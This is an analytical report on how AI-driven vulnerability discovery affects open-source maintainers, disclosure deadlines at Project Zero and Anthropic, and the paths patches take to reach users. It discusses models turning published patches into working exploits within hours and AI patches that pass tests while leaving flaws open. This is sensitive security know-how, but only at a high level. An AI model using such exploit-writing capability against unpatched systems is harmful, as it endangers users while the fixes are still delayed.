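In Glasswing's figures, for example, 97 of 1,596 reports had a known patch in May, which left 1,499 without one. Over the next 5.4 months, the total number of reports grew by about 650 a month and the number of patches by about 100, so the backlog grew by about 550 a month and reached 4,458 in November.

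Doubling the number of fixes to 200 a month would barely help, because the backlog would still grow by 450 a month. To stop it growing, maintainers would have to fix flaws six and a half times as fast as they do now. Even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws now, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog at 100 fixes a month. In this model, better detection makes the backlog grow faster because it raises *r* without changing *f*.

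The calculation assumes that reports arrived steadily, but many came in large batches. It also assumes that only a patch closes a report, although maintainers can reject one. Curl's maintainers rejected only four of the 45 outright, so rejections alone would not shrink the backlog much. Most of the rest were ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. If only 11% of the 4,458 open reports were vulnerabilities, as at curl, there would be about 500. The real number is probably higher, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious, and Claude had rated almost all of curl's findings low.

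A long backlog is tolerable if maintainers fix the dangerous flaws first. To do that, they need to know which flaws are dangerous, and judging severity is one of the steps where AI is still weak.

### Companies that fix their own code

Large software companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in its October 2026 release, according to Hackaday, after nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times its usual monthly number. It fixed another 1,093 in November, for a total of about 3,500 in three months. Microsoft attributes the increase to using language models to find bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

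Hackaday also reports that a single Linux kernel update from Debian, a volunteer-run distribution of Linux, listed more than 1,200 flaws. A distribution mostly collects fixes written by the kernel's own developers, so this total does not measure how many fixes Debian wrote. VulnCheck's count of 100,000 flaws for the year measures how many became public, not how many have a fix. The growth is also not necessarily all due to AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the increase to easier discovery, but it looks only at 21 well-known organisations, to keep out unreliable submissions from elsewhere.

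Companies have advantages over volunteers. They employ the people who wrote the code, can move engineers from new features to repairs, and don't have to persuade a stranger that a flaw matters. In Anthropic's own comparison, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after the release of its Claude Security tool. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to businesses fixing their own code.

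The 2,100 figure is Anthropic's own count for its own product, and the company does not break it down by severity or say how many of the fixes proved effective. Still, Opus 4.7 was an ordinary public model, weaker at this work than Mythos Preview. Customers' results with it suggest that open-source fixes are slow more because too few people have the time and authority to accept them than because models can't draft them.

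### When an AI-written patch is wrong

An AI system can often write a plausible fix. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source code, and patched 43 of them. Two months later, Google announced that its own repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it. CodeMender's fixes averaged 12 a month, compared with the 650 reports a month that maintainers were getting from Anthropic in 2026.

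Human review is necessary because a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, the program from the previous section copies a user's name into a space for 64 characters, and the bug report includes a 500-character name that crashes it. An AI agent adds a length check to the login page and reruns the test, and the program no longer crashes. But if the page for editing a profile uses the same copying code, an attacker can still exploit the flaw by entering the long name there. Anyone who reads the patch can also learn where to look for the flaw.

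Now suppose the agent puts the check in the right place but rejects any name longer than 32 characters. This blocks the attack on every page, but it also blocks logins by people with 40-character names. If the project has no test with a name of that length, nobody will notice until users complain. A crash test can show only that one particular input no longer works, so other dangerous inputs may still succeed and legitimate ones may now fail.

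More thorough testing helps with both problems. A second model can try to attack the patched program, and automated tools can feed the old and new versions the same inputs and flag differences. But a security fix is supposed to change what the program does with some inputs, so someone still has to know what the program was meant to do to tell whether a difference is an error. For example, a patch based on the curl finding that got the problem backwards would have correctly implemented a mistaken idea of what the program should do.

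Human programmers make the same mistakes. Hackaday describes a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software for which the company quietly released an incomplete fix in 2018. In 2026 a researcher found that home routers from three of Belgium's four main internet providers were still vulnerable. An AI's patch saves a maintainer time only if checking it is faster than writing one. It probably is for a small mistake like a missing length check. For a flaw in the design of a login system, most of the work is understanding the problem, and a maintainer who accepts a patch without understanding it saves time but exposes every user to the risk that the patch is wrong.

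Anthropic seems to accept this division of labour. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it includes a candidate patch when its tools produce one, labels where the patch came from, and offers to work with the maintainer on a version fit for release.

### Maintainers who asked for a pause

For a while, the main complaint about AI was that it produced worthless reports of software flaws. People would ask a chatbot to find a flaw in a well-known project, then submit its answer unchecked, hoping for a reward. Google has suspended the programme that paid for reports of flaws in its open-source software because false reports had overwhelmed the people reading them. It will reconsider the suspension in 2027.

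Better models have partly replaced false reports with correct ones, which take more work because each needs a fix, a test, an advisory and a release, while a false report can simply be closed. Anderegg (2026), in *On curl and Mythos*, notes that the "AI slop" sent to curl gave way within a few months to almost entirely legitimate reports, which kept coming at the same pace. The rate of security reports to curl had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

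Anthropic says that several maintainers have told it they are severely short of capacity, and that some have asked it to report flaws more slowly. It now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports. This is considerate, but maintainers can't fix a flaw while Anthropic is holding it back, and anyone else with a good enough model may find it in the meantime.

curl's maintainers went further and refused all vulnerability reports for July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, told people that whatever they found would have to wait until 3 August, and that the security email address would be "a dead end" too. He wrote afterwards that the relief was almost immediate. The team reviewed features that had been waiting and returned to parts of the code it had neglected, because vulnerability reports had been taking up all its attention. Several other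 projects took a similar break.

Stenberg called curl's month-long pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though when it ended he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it. The pause did not reduce the number of flaws in curl, but it may still have been good for security if the alternative was losing the people who fix them. ITPro reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers will eventually "just burn out and give up".

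ITPro also quotes Natalie Silvanovich, an engineer at Project Zero, who offers the best evidence against this gloomy view. She said that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. This shows that volunteers can fix flaws quickly when a specialist team sends them useful reports, but they may not be able to keep up that pace with hundreds of reports at once. Maintainers also have good reason to put Project Zero's reports first, because it has a record of publishing flaws promptly.

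More money would let some maintainers do this work as a job. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The companies that depend on the software have been less willing to pay, at least for curl. During the July pause, curl's developers kept helping customers with paid support contracts, so any business worried about a month without security fixes could have bought one, but Stenberg reports that none did. He took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, though it could equally mean that they expected somebody else to pay.

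## How long a flaw can be kept secret while it is fixed

A maintainer with a backlog of reports relies on nobody else knowing what is in them. People who find a flaw and want it fixed usually report it privately and publish the details after an agreed or fixed period. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and an embargo is the period when everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter periods because they no longer expect such secrets to last.

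### Where the 90 days came from

Someone who finds a flaw could publish it at once, but then attackers would learn of it before users had a fix. Leaving the timing to the vendor often meant waiting six months or more. A fixed deadline is a compromise between the two. Google (2015) called 90 days "middle-of-the-road" when it extended Project Zero's rule to the rest of the company. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120 days.

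Vendors seem to have responded to disclosure deadlines. Project Zero (2019, since updated) reports that one vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By July 2025 the team had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a patch.

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day norm rests on four assumptions, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. These are that the person reporting a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, that anyone else who finds it will also take their time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start on the fix, and that attackers will need days or weeks to turn that fix into an exploit. Anand thinks AI has made all four false.

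Google wrote in 2015 that when its researchers found a flaw in a high-profile target, advanced attackers often knew of it already. Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days was presumably still tolerable because there were few such attackers and most criminals could not have found the flaw themselves.

### The odds of a second finder

Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. Let *p* be the probability that this happens to a given flaw within a year. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within *T* days is

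1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/365)

1 − *p* is the chance that the secret survives a year, and the exponent scales that chance to a shorter period. In 2017 RAND Corporation researchers estimated *p* at about 5.7%, while Herr, Schneier and Morris put it at 15–20%. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Chance in a year | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
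| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 17.2% | 31.5% | 43.3% |

At the 2017 rates, if a finder kept a flaw secret for 90 days, usually nobody else would have found it in that time. But when many flaws are kept secret, other people are likely to find some of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by November 2026. If all of them were real flaws, other people would find about 70 to 270 of them within 90 days, even at the 2017 rates.

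The formula assumes a constant daily risk, which is now doubtful. When a company releases a better model, many people are likely to use it to search the same popular code for flaws in the same few weeks. Much of the year's risk then comes in those first weeks, so cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 removes less of it than the table implies. The formula also treats every second finder the same, whether they report the flaw or use it in an attack.

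### Has rediscovery become more common?

In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. The vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. According to The Decoder, one of the people who sort these reports also told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asks how many others found the store's flaw and didn't report it.

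Anand's example is one flaw in one shop, presumably chosen because it was striking. A mistake that lets people shop for free is also easier to notice and confirm than one deep inside an operating system. To estimate *p* from cases like this, we would need to know how many other flaws reported in those six weeks had only one finder.

Anthropic is in a better position to measure the change because it has sent out thousands of reports. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it reports "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no figure. Some rediscoveries are publicly known. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE had found and written a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Cases like this, and the 18 flaws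 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, show that rediscovery happens, but they can't show that it is rising because there is no earlier period to compare them with.

Faster discovery should also make separate teams more likely to find the same flaw, unless the number of flaws within reach grows just as fast. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and other teams may have sped up as much. If a program contains *N* flaws that current tools could find, and another team finds *m* of them at random, the chance that it has found a given flaw is *m*/*N*. That chance stays the same if better models raise both *m* and *N* tenfold. But teams don't search at random, and those using the same model probably find the same flaws first. Rediscovery has therefore very likely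 risen, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

### Copy Fail: four weeks with a public fix

Rediscovery can expose a secret flaw, but so can the fix itself, as two Linux cases from spring 2026 show. Linux kernel developers work on the source code in public. Distributions such as Ubuntu and SUSE then package the kernel, often an older version, and ship it to users.

Copy Fail was a flaw in the Linux kernel, present since 2017, that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. A researcher at the security company Theori suspected a weakness in one part of the code and scanned it with the firm's AI tool, which found the flaw in about an hour. According to the timeline in Im (2026), *Copy Fail*, Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March. Developers proposed and reviewed patches on 25 March and added the fix to the main public source code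 on 1 April. Theori published a full description and a working exploit on 29 April.

Several distributions were still preparing patched packages, according to Help Net Security's *Linux developers weigh emergency “killswitch” for vulnerable kernel functions*. Two days later, CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (Borecraft, 2026).

The fix had been public for 28 days when Theori published its exploit, but the distributions had seen little sign that it was urgent. On 25 April the kernel team gave Copy Fail a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which didn't stand out among the 168 flaws it scored that day, all between 7.1 and 9.8. James (2026), a developer at the Gentoo distribution, complained on a public security mailing list that the kernel's developers had known the flaw was more serious than that. Theori had sent them a working exploit with its report, and a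 message on one of their public lists had hinted at the problem on 27 March.

Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, replied that the security team gets reports of this type all the time. He thought Copy Fail looked special only in hindsight, because Theori had published its exploit. When another participant asked him to give distributions a week's private warning before such publications, he refused. He explained that his team isn't allowed to notify anyone early, or it would have to tell everyone about everything, and that the legal and government agencies involved would accept no other policy. He generally advises users to run the latest kernel release, which contains every known fix, but those who get an older kernel from their distribution have to wait for it to supply the fixes.

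None of these accounts mentions an attack before 29 April. Fixing the flaw quietly may therefore have hidden it from attackers for four weeks, but it also hid the flaw from the distributions.

### Dirty Frag: an embargo that began too late

On 29 and 30 April another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, privately reported two more kernel flaws, together called Dirty Frag, that also gave an ordinary user full control. He sent patches for them to the public mailing list for the kernel's networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim.

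On 5 May a maintainer merged the fix for one flaw into a public copy of the source code. Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, said publicly that the change looked like another Copy Fail. A researcher who goes by SiCk read the change, worked out what it fixed, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May.

On the same day, Kim sent the details and his own exploit to a private list for Linux distributions, under an embargo due to end on 12 May. The embargo lasted a few hours, until Kim learned that an exploit was already public and published everything with the distributions' agreement. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

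The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. But SiCk (2026) wrote on the public security list that he worked only from the published fix, had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know it existed. His account covers only one of the exploits then in circulation, and The Record reported that nobody knew who the third party was, so there may have been another leak. The embargo could have failed without one, because it covered Kim's description and exploit but not the fix, which revealed much the same information and had already been in public code for two days and on a public mailing list for about a week.

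James thanked SiCk for the correction and added that it shows how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk does not mention using AI, and he had Spengler's remark to guide him, but a language model can do much of the same work. In another of his cases, Anand downloaded the changes from a set of React security patches and, with a model's help, had a working exploit 30 minutes later.

Developers could avoid a repeat by preparing security fixes in private and publishing them only when the distributions' packages are ready, but fewer people would then review each fix. Otherwise the distributions have to ship their packages within hours of a fix appearing in public. After the two incidents, one kernel developer proposed letting administrators switch off a vulnerable function until the fix reaches them.

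### What Project Zero and Anthropic changed

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. The team then waited another 30 days before publishing details, so that users had time to install the patch. If the vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the details came out on day 77.

Silvanovich announced the new policy, "Full X", on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not there is a patch. X is 90 at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. In the first stage, the details in both examples above come out on day 90, which is earlier for the slow vendor but 13 days later for the fast one.

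Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can get the details from the patch. Silvanovich argues that withholding them gives users "a false sense of secrecy". The team will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but this no longer affects the disclosure date. It used to exchange several messages with a vendor to settle whether a single flaw counted as fixed, but it now has too many reports to do that. It still allows exceptions for flaws under attack, flaws that others have already published, and vendors who want the details out sooner. Hardware makers may occasionally get longer, as they did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which were disclosed after 216 days.

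Anthropic announced its own change three days after Project Zero. Its new deadlines apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Severity | Does not affect the date | Sets the deadline |
| No patch by the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes, but may first allow 14 more days |
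| Full details after a patch | On the original deadline | Generally 30 days after the patch |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days, under Google's separate policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

If a vendor patches a critical flaw 29 days after the report, Project Zero's 2028 rule gives users one day before the details come out, while Anthropic's gives them 30. Anthropic evidently still believes that withholding the details protects people while they install a patch, although its own researchers had shown that a model can write exploits from patches within hours. That belief is compatible with the finding because Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit for most of the patches in the test, and a full technical description might have helped it with some of those.

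Infosecurity Magazine points out that the two organisations also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw, but not how likely the attacker is to find it. This is mostly right for choosing a publication date. A more severe flaw makes it worse to leave unpatched users unaware, but it also makes it worse to publish before there is a patch, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Severity matters more for deciding what to fix first. Project Zero reports only serious flaws, so it has less need to sort them for the vendor, whereas Anthropic's reports range from critical to trivial.

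One weakness of Anthropic's system is that it rewards maintainers for rating flaws as less severe. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days to fix it. Maintainers already rate Claude's findings much lower than Claude does, often with good reason.

The new deadlines also don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. This exception could be large, because most of the reports tallied on Anthropic's dashboard in November had gone to maintainers without the usual outside review. However, Anthropic's staff may have checked some of them.

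### Who bears the risk of a missed deadline

The obvious objection to a shorter deadline is that it will expose more unfixed flaws. Project Zero used to answer that publishing a few of them barely helped attackers, because turning one of its reports into a real attack took a lot of skilled work, and anyone who could do that could find other flaws to use instead. AI has weakened the first reason by making the skilled work easier, but it has strengthened the second because more attackers can now find flaws for themselves.

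Which effect matters more depends on the rediscovery rate, *p*. Suppose a shorter deadline gets 95 of 100 flaws fixed 30 days sooner, while the other five become public without a patch. If *p* is 20%, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in 30 days is 1.8%, so the faster fixes prevent fewer than two rediscoveries, too few to justify publishing five unpatched flaws. If *p* is 90%, they prevent about 16, and the shorter deadline is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is a *p* of about 48%, or higher if many of the second finders would have reported the flaw instead of using it to attack.

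This comparison is crude, since it counts flaws instead of damage and the five failures are hypothetical. It does show that the 2017 estimates would not justify the change, so Project Zero and Anthropic must believe that rediscovery is now far more common, or that very few vendors will miss the new deadlines.

Project Zero has some grounds for the second belief. Vendors missed both the deadline and a 14-day grace period for only 60 of the 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015 and July 2025. When critics predicted that maintainers would burn out, Silvanovich pointed out that volunteer projects had fixed all the flaws it reported to them in 2026 within 31 days. Anthropic is in a much weaker position, because only 12% of the findings it had reported by November had a known patch. Applying strict deadlines to reports like those would make thousands of flaws public, many of them minor.

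So far Anthropic has not strictly enforced its 90-day deadline. About three weeks after its public dashboard launched in May, Garrity noticed ten findings that had passed the deadline without being published, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports under the policy that starts on 1 January. Maintainers have little reason to hurry if nobody enforces the deadline, but when a volunteer can't keep up, publishing an unfixed flaw mostly hurts users.

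Vendors raised a different problem when Project Zero consulted them, which was that a tight deadline pushes them to fix the flaws that carry it, even when someone else has reported a worse one without a deadline. They also warned that companies with no hope of meeting the date might stop trying, which is partly why Project Zero is phasing in its change over more than a year. The team had earlier suggested that vendors would go back to ranking flaws by impact once more researchers set deadlines. That seems optimistic for a software project that can fix only a third of the reports it receives in a month. If every report is due in 30 days, the project can't use the deadlines to decide where to start. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys considers the vendors' objection fair, but told ITPro that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

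A 30-day deadline also makes it harder for volunteers to take a break, as curl's maintainers did in July 2026. If Anthropic had sent them a reviewed report of a critical flaw on 1 July under its new policy, it would have turned to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. By default, it would have published the details on 31 July, before the maintainers reopened their inbox.

The deadline also does not speed up the findings that Anthropic holds back to avoid overwhelming a maintainer, because it starts only on the day of the report.

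## The route from a finished fix to a user's machine

Disclosure deadlines apply to whoever writes the fix, but most of the others who handle it before it runs on a user's machine have no deadline. A browser maker can deliver a fix almost by itself, while a fix for a phone may need a component maker, a phone maker and a mobile network to act in turn.

Attackers can study a fix for open-source software such as Firefox while it waits for release, but they can't study a Windows fix until it ships. If nobody else has found the flaw, a two-week delay before release is therefore more dangerous for Firefox than for Windows.

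### Browsers that update themselves

Once a developer has added a fix to the browser's public code, release managers put it into a version, the browser downloads that version in the background, and the user restarts the browser.

The 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied had a median wait of 19 days between the public fix and the release. Those fixes came out in February and March 2026, when Mozilla released a major version every four weeks and scheduled one smaller update, called a dot release, in between. Meehan (2026), who works on Firefox releases, acknowledged in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that finished fixes sometimes waited weeks under that schedule. From May, Mozilla planned a dot release every week that had no major version. Each one still needed a build, approval from testers and a staged rollout, which sends an update to a few machines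 first in case it breaks something. Release managers could also skip a week.

Mozilla soon changed the schedule again. Since 1 September it has released a major version every two weeks, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), and it expects to make fewer dot releases. A fix that just misses a version could therefore wait two weeks, unless Mozilla decides it justifies an extra release. Even so, the typical wait is probably shorter than 19 days, because major versions now come twice as often.

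Google says in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that it takes one to two days to assess, fix, test and release a Chrome security fix, but that fixes in its main code typically take weeks to reach the version most people use. This is probably because Google copies serious fixes straight into the current version, which gets a security update every week, while other fixes wait for the next major version. In July Google was testing two security updates a week. Major versions have come every two weeks instead of every four since 8 September, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes*. Organisations that can't keep up can use an edition on an eight-week cycle, according to SC Media's *Google Chrome accelerates release cycle to bi-weekly updates*, though Google recommends the two-week cycle for most of their staff.

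A release doesn't reach everyone on the same day either. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced that a July update with 370 security fixes would roll out "over the coming days/weeks".

After that, Chrome keeps running the old code until the user restarts it, so someone who leaves it open for a month is using a month-old browser even though the new one is already on the disk. Google says the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk from n-days, but doesn't say how long the wait usually lasts.

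### Windows: the second Tuesday and the rings

A finished Windows fix normally waits for Microsoft's next monthly release. These releases are four or five weeks apart, so a fix finished at a random time waits about 15 days on average. Microsoft uses some of that time for testing. It also offers organisations a preview of the next update two weeks in advance, according to its *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026). The preview contains new features and reliability improvements but no security fixes, so administrators can use it to find some incompatibilities early, but not those that the security fixes cause.

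Home computers download and install the monthly update automatically and try to restart when nobody is using them. Since 28 July 2026, driver, firmware and .NET updates that need a restart have generally waited for the monthly update so that one restart is enough, according to Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026), though emergency fixes do not wait for the monthly update.

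Windows still lets owners pause updates for up to 35 days, and in April 2026 Microsoft began letting them renew the pause as many times as they like. Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026), which responded to complaints about badly timed restarts, also promised that people could always restart or shut down without installing a waiting update. Three days later the employee who wrote that post, AriaUpdated (2026), published *Protect your estate*, a post about attacks that urged organisations to install security updates within three days, when many had allowed 14 or 28. Microsoft evidently worries that home users who find updates too annoying will try to avoid them altogether.

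Many organisations manage their computers with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that divides them into groups called rings and updates one ring after another. Xiao and colleagues report that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled machines, and forces a restart on day 11. They think this is faster than most patching. The preset schedule in Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups policies*, as it stood in July 2025, is somewhat slower for the last machines:

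| Ring | Patch offered | Deadline for installing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Ring 1 | Day 1 | Day 3 |
| Ring 2 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| Ring 3 | Day 9 | Day 14 |
| Last | Day 10 | Day 13 |

A grace period can add as many as two days outside the test ring. Organisations can change all these settings, which may explain the difference between the two accounts. With the preset schedule, 90% of machines could be offered the patch by day 7 only if Ring 3 and the last ring together held no more than 10% of them.

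Xiao and colleagues add that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any machine received the patch. That isn't quite right under the preset schedule, because test machines get the patch at once, but most of an organisation's computers wait at least a day.

The restart adds further delay. Organisations typically allow three to five days after installation before forcing a restart, according to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026). Hotpatching, which applies an update to running software, removes this wait on machines that support it. For other machines, Microsoft now recommends settings that total less than six days: under three days before a machine is offered the patch, at most one day until the deadline and a grace period of at most two days, according to *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours*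 (Windows Latest, 2026).

### Linux and the upstream gap

No single company controls the route for Linux. The kernel's developers add a fix to the main source code, and other developers copy it into the stable branches, which are older versions that still receive fixes. Each distribution takes the fix from one of these branches or adapts it to its own, even older kernel, then builds and tests a package. The owner of the computer installs the package and restarts the machine.

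The upstream gap here is the time between a fix entering the kernel's main code and appearing in a distribution's package. For Copy Fail, the kernel flaw from spring 2026, this gap was at least 28 days on several distributions.

That was probably slower than usual for such a serious flaw. A distribution can prioritise a fix only if it knows the fix is urgent, so the delay depends partly on how much the kernel's developers tell it.

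Distributions could shorten the gap by always shipping the newest kernel, but many of their customers chose an older one on purpose. A company may run a database or hardware that its supplier has tested only with that version. The distribution adapts each fix to the older kernel, so the company avoids an upgrade that might break something but waits longer for the fix.

Installing a new kernel package changes only the files on disk. The computer keeps running the kernel it loaded into memory when it started, so a server can show the corrected version as installed but still run the vulnerable one until it restarts. Administrators often postpone the restart because it interrupts everyone using the server.

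### Android: 109 days from fix to phone

Google writes Android, chip makers supply the software that runs their hardware, and phone makers combine the two and add their own changes. Mobile networks often have to approve the result before customers get it. Google Project Zero (2026) followed one flaw through most of this chain.

The flaw was in a Dolby audio decoder that most Android phone makers include. Google's Messages app automatically transcribes incoming audio, so an attacker could reach the flaw by sending an audio message, even if the phone's owner never opened it.

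| Date | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reported the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| 18 September | ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, got the first fix | 84 |
| 8 October | Google's Pixel phone team received the fix | 104 |
| 15 October | Project Zero published the flaw | 111 |
| 12 November | Samsung released a patch | 139 |
| 5 January 2026 | Google released a patch for Pixel phones | 193 |

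Dolby had a working fix by 18 September at the latest. Samsung's customers waited another 55 days for it, and Pixel owners waited 109. Dolby's slow delivery accounts for only 20 of those 109 days. Google's phone team had the fix for the other 89, and the flaw was public for 82 of them.

Project Zero partly blames Dolby's advisory, in which Dolby said the flaw might increase the risk if an attacker combined it with other known Pixel flaws. Attackers do need another flaw to take over the whole phone, but Project Zero points out that this is true of almost all modern vulnerabilities. Google's Android team rated the flaw moderate because the decoder has limited access to the rest of the phone. Samsung rated it critical and patched it first. Google has since changed its rules to rate future flaws of this kind as critical.

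The second flaw Project Zero needed to take over a Pixel 9 was in a driver, the software that operates a particular piece of hardware. Google patched it 200 days after the report. When a Project Zero researcher found an equally dangerous driver flaw in the Pixel 10, Google patched it in 71 days. According to Project Zero, this was the first time Android had patched one of that researcher's driver reports within 90 days. Google had rated the Pixel 10 flaw high from the start, instead of moderate. Both figures include the time spent writing the fixes, so they can't be compared directly with the 109 days for Dolby.

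All of this concerns Samsung and Google, two of the companies that release regular patches. Other phone makers may take longer or release nothing, and owners may also have to wait for their mobile network to approve a patch. Google can update some parts of Android directly through its Play Store, without going through the phone maker or the network. It couldn't do this for the Dolby decoder, because the decoder isn't part of Android and phone makers add it themselves.

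Phone makers can't ask a supplier for a fix they haven't heard of. To help, Willis announced in 2025 that Project Zero would start naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the deadline, while keeping the technical details private until later. A phone maker that uses the product can then ask its supplier when to expect a patch. The notice doesn't require anyone to act quickly, though, and in the Dolby case Google's phone team had the fix for almost three months before its customers did.

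### Copies that an update doesn't reach

Much software uses libraries, which are ready-made code that other people wrote for common tasks. Sometimes all the programs on a computer share one copy of a library, so a single update fixes it for all of them. But many programs include their own copy, and updating the shared one doesn't fix those.

Organisations use GitLab to store and manage their source code. In autumn 2026, GitLab patched a flaw that let outsiders run code on its customers' servers. The flaw had the highest possible severity score and affected every version of GitLab since 2014. According to Hackaday, the mistake was in Onigmo, a text-searching component that GitLab includes in its own packages. Even if an administrator had updated the server's shared copy of Onigmo, the server would still have been vulnerable until GitLab released a version with a corrected copy.

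Chrome, a much larger example, relies on more than 2,300 outside components and sends about 1,700 of them to users in some form. Google is starting to update these automatically to their latest versions instead of waiting for news of a flaw. It also withholds the details of a flaw in a shared library until other projects that use the library have fixed it. This gives those projects some protection, but attackers may still learn about the flaw from Chrome's public code.

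Some copies are harder to replace because they are built into the finished program. Hackaday reports that a researcher proved eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had generated eight of its secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out. One key was the number 4. An attacker with such a key could have made a fake website look genuine to any program that trusted the company.

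Google blocked the keys in Chrome within two hours of the report, and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox within three. The makers of the programming language Go also blocked them in Go's standard code. But Go copies this code into each program when a developer builds it, so developers had to rebuild and release their existing programs, and users had to install the new versions. Cameras and household appliances may keep trusting the keys for years, because many contain their own list of trusted companies that nobody updates.

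The owner of a product often cannot find out which libraries it contains. Someone who reads that a library has a serious flaw may therefore not know that they need an update or whom to ask for it.

### Industrial, medical and household devices

Fixes often take longest to reach embedded devices, which are computers built into equipment such as factory controllers, hospital scanners and home routers. Xiao and colleagues mention three reasons: fixed maintenance periods, software that only the vendor can change, and contracts that promise the equipment will keep running.

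An industrial controller may run a process that is expensive or dangerous to interrupt. If a factory stops for maintenance once a year, a patch finished at a random time will wait six months on average, even if the controller's maker releases it at once and the factory installs it at the next stop. The schedule makes sense for the factory because a controller that fails during an update could stop production for days.

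The vendor may be the only one able to install updates on medical equipment that runs Windows, such as some of the NHS's MRI scanners at the time of WannaCry. A Windows patch does not protect such a scanner until the vendor has checked that the scanner still works properly with the patch and has sent it to the hospital.

Home routers are cheaper and easier to restart, but they can be just as hard to patch. The flaw that Broadcom only partly fixed in its Wi-Fi software in 2018 has existed since at least 2010. It lets someone nearby take control of a router without knowing its password. Broadcom later suggested that router makers switch to a different, open-source program, but Hackaday says that switch will effectively never happen for some older chips.

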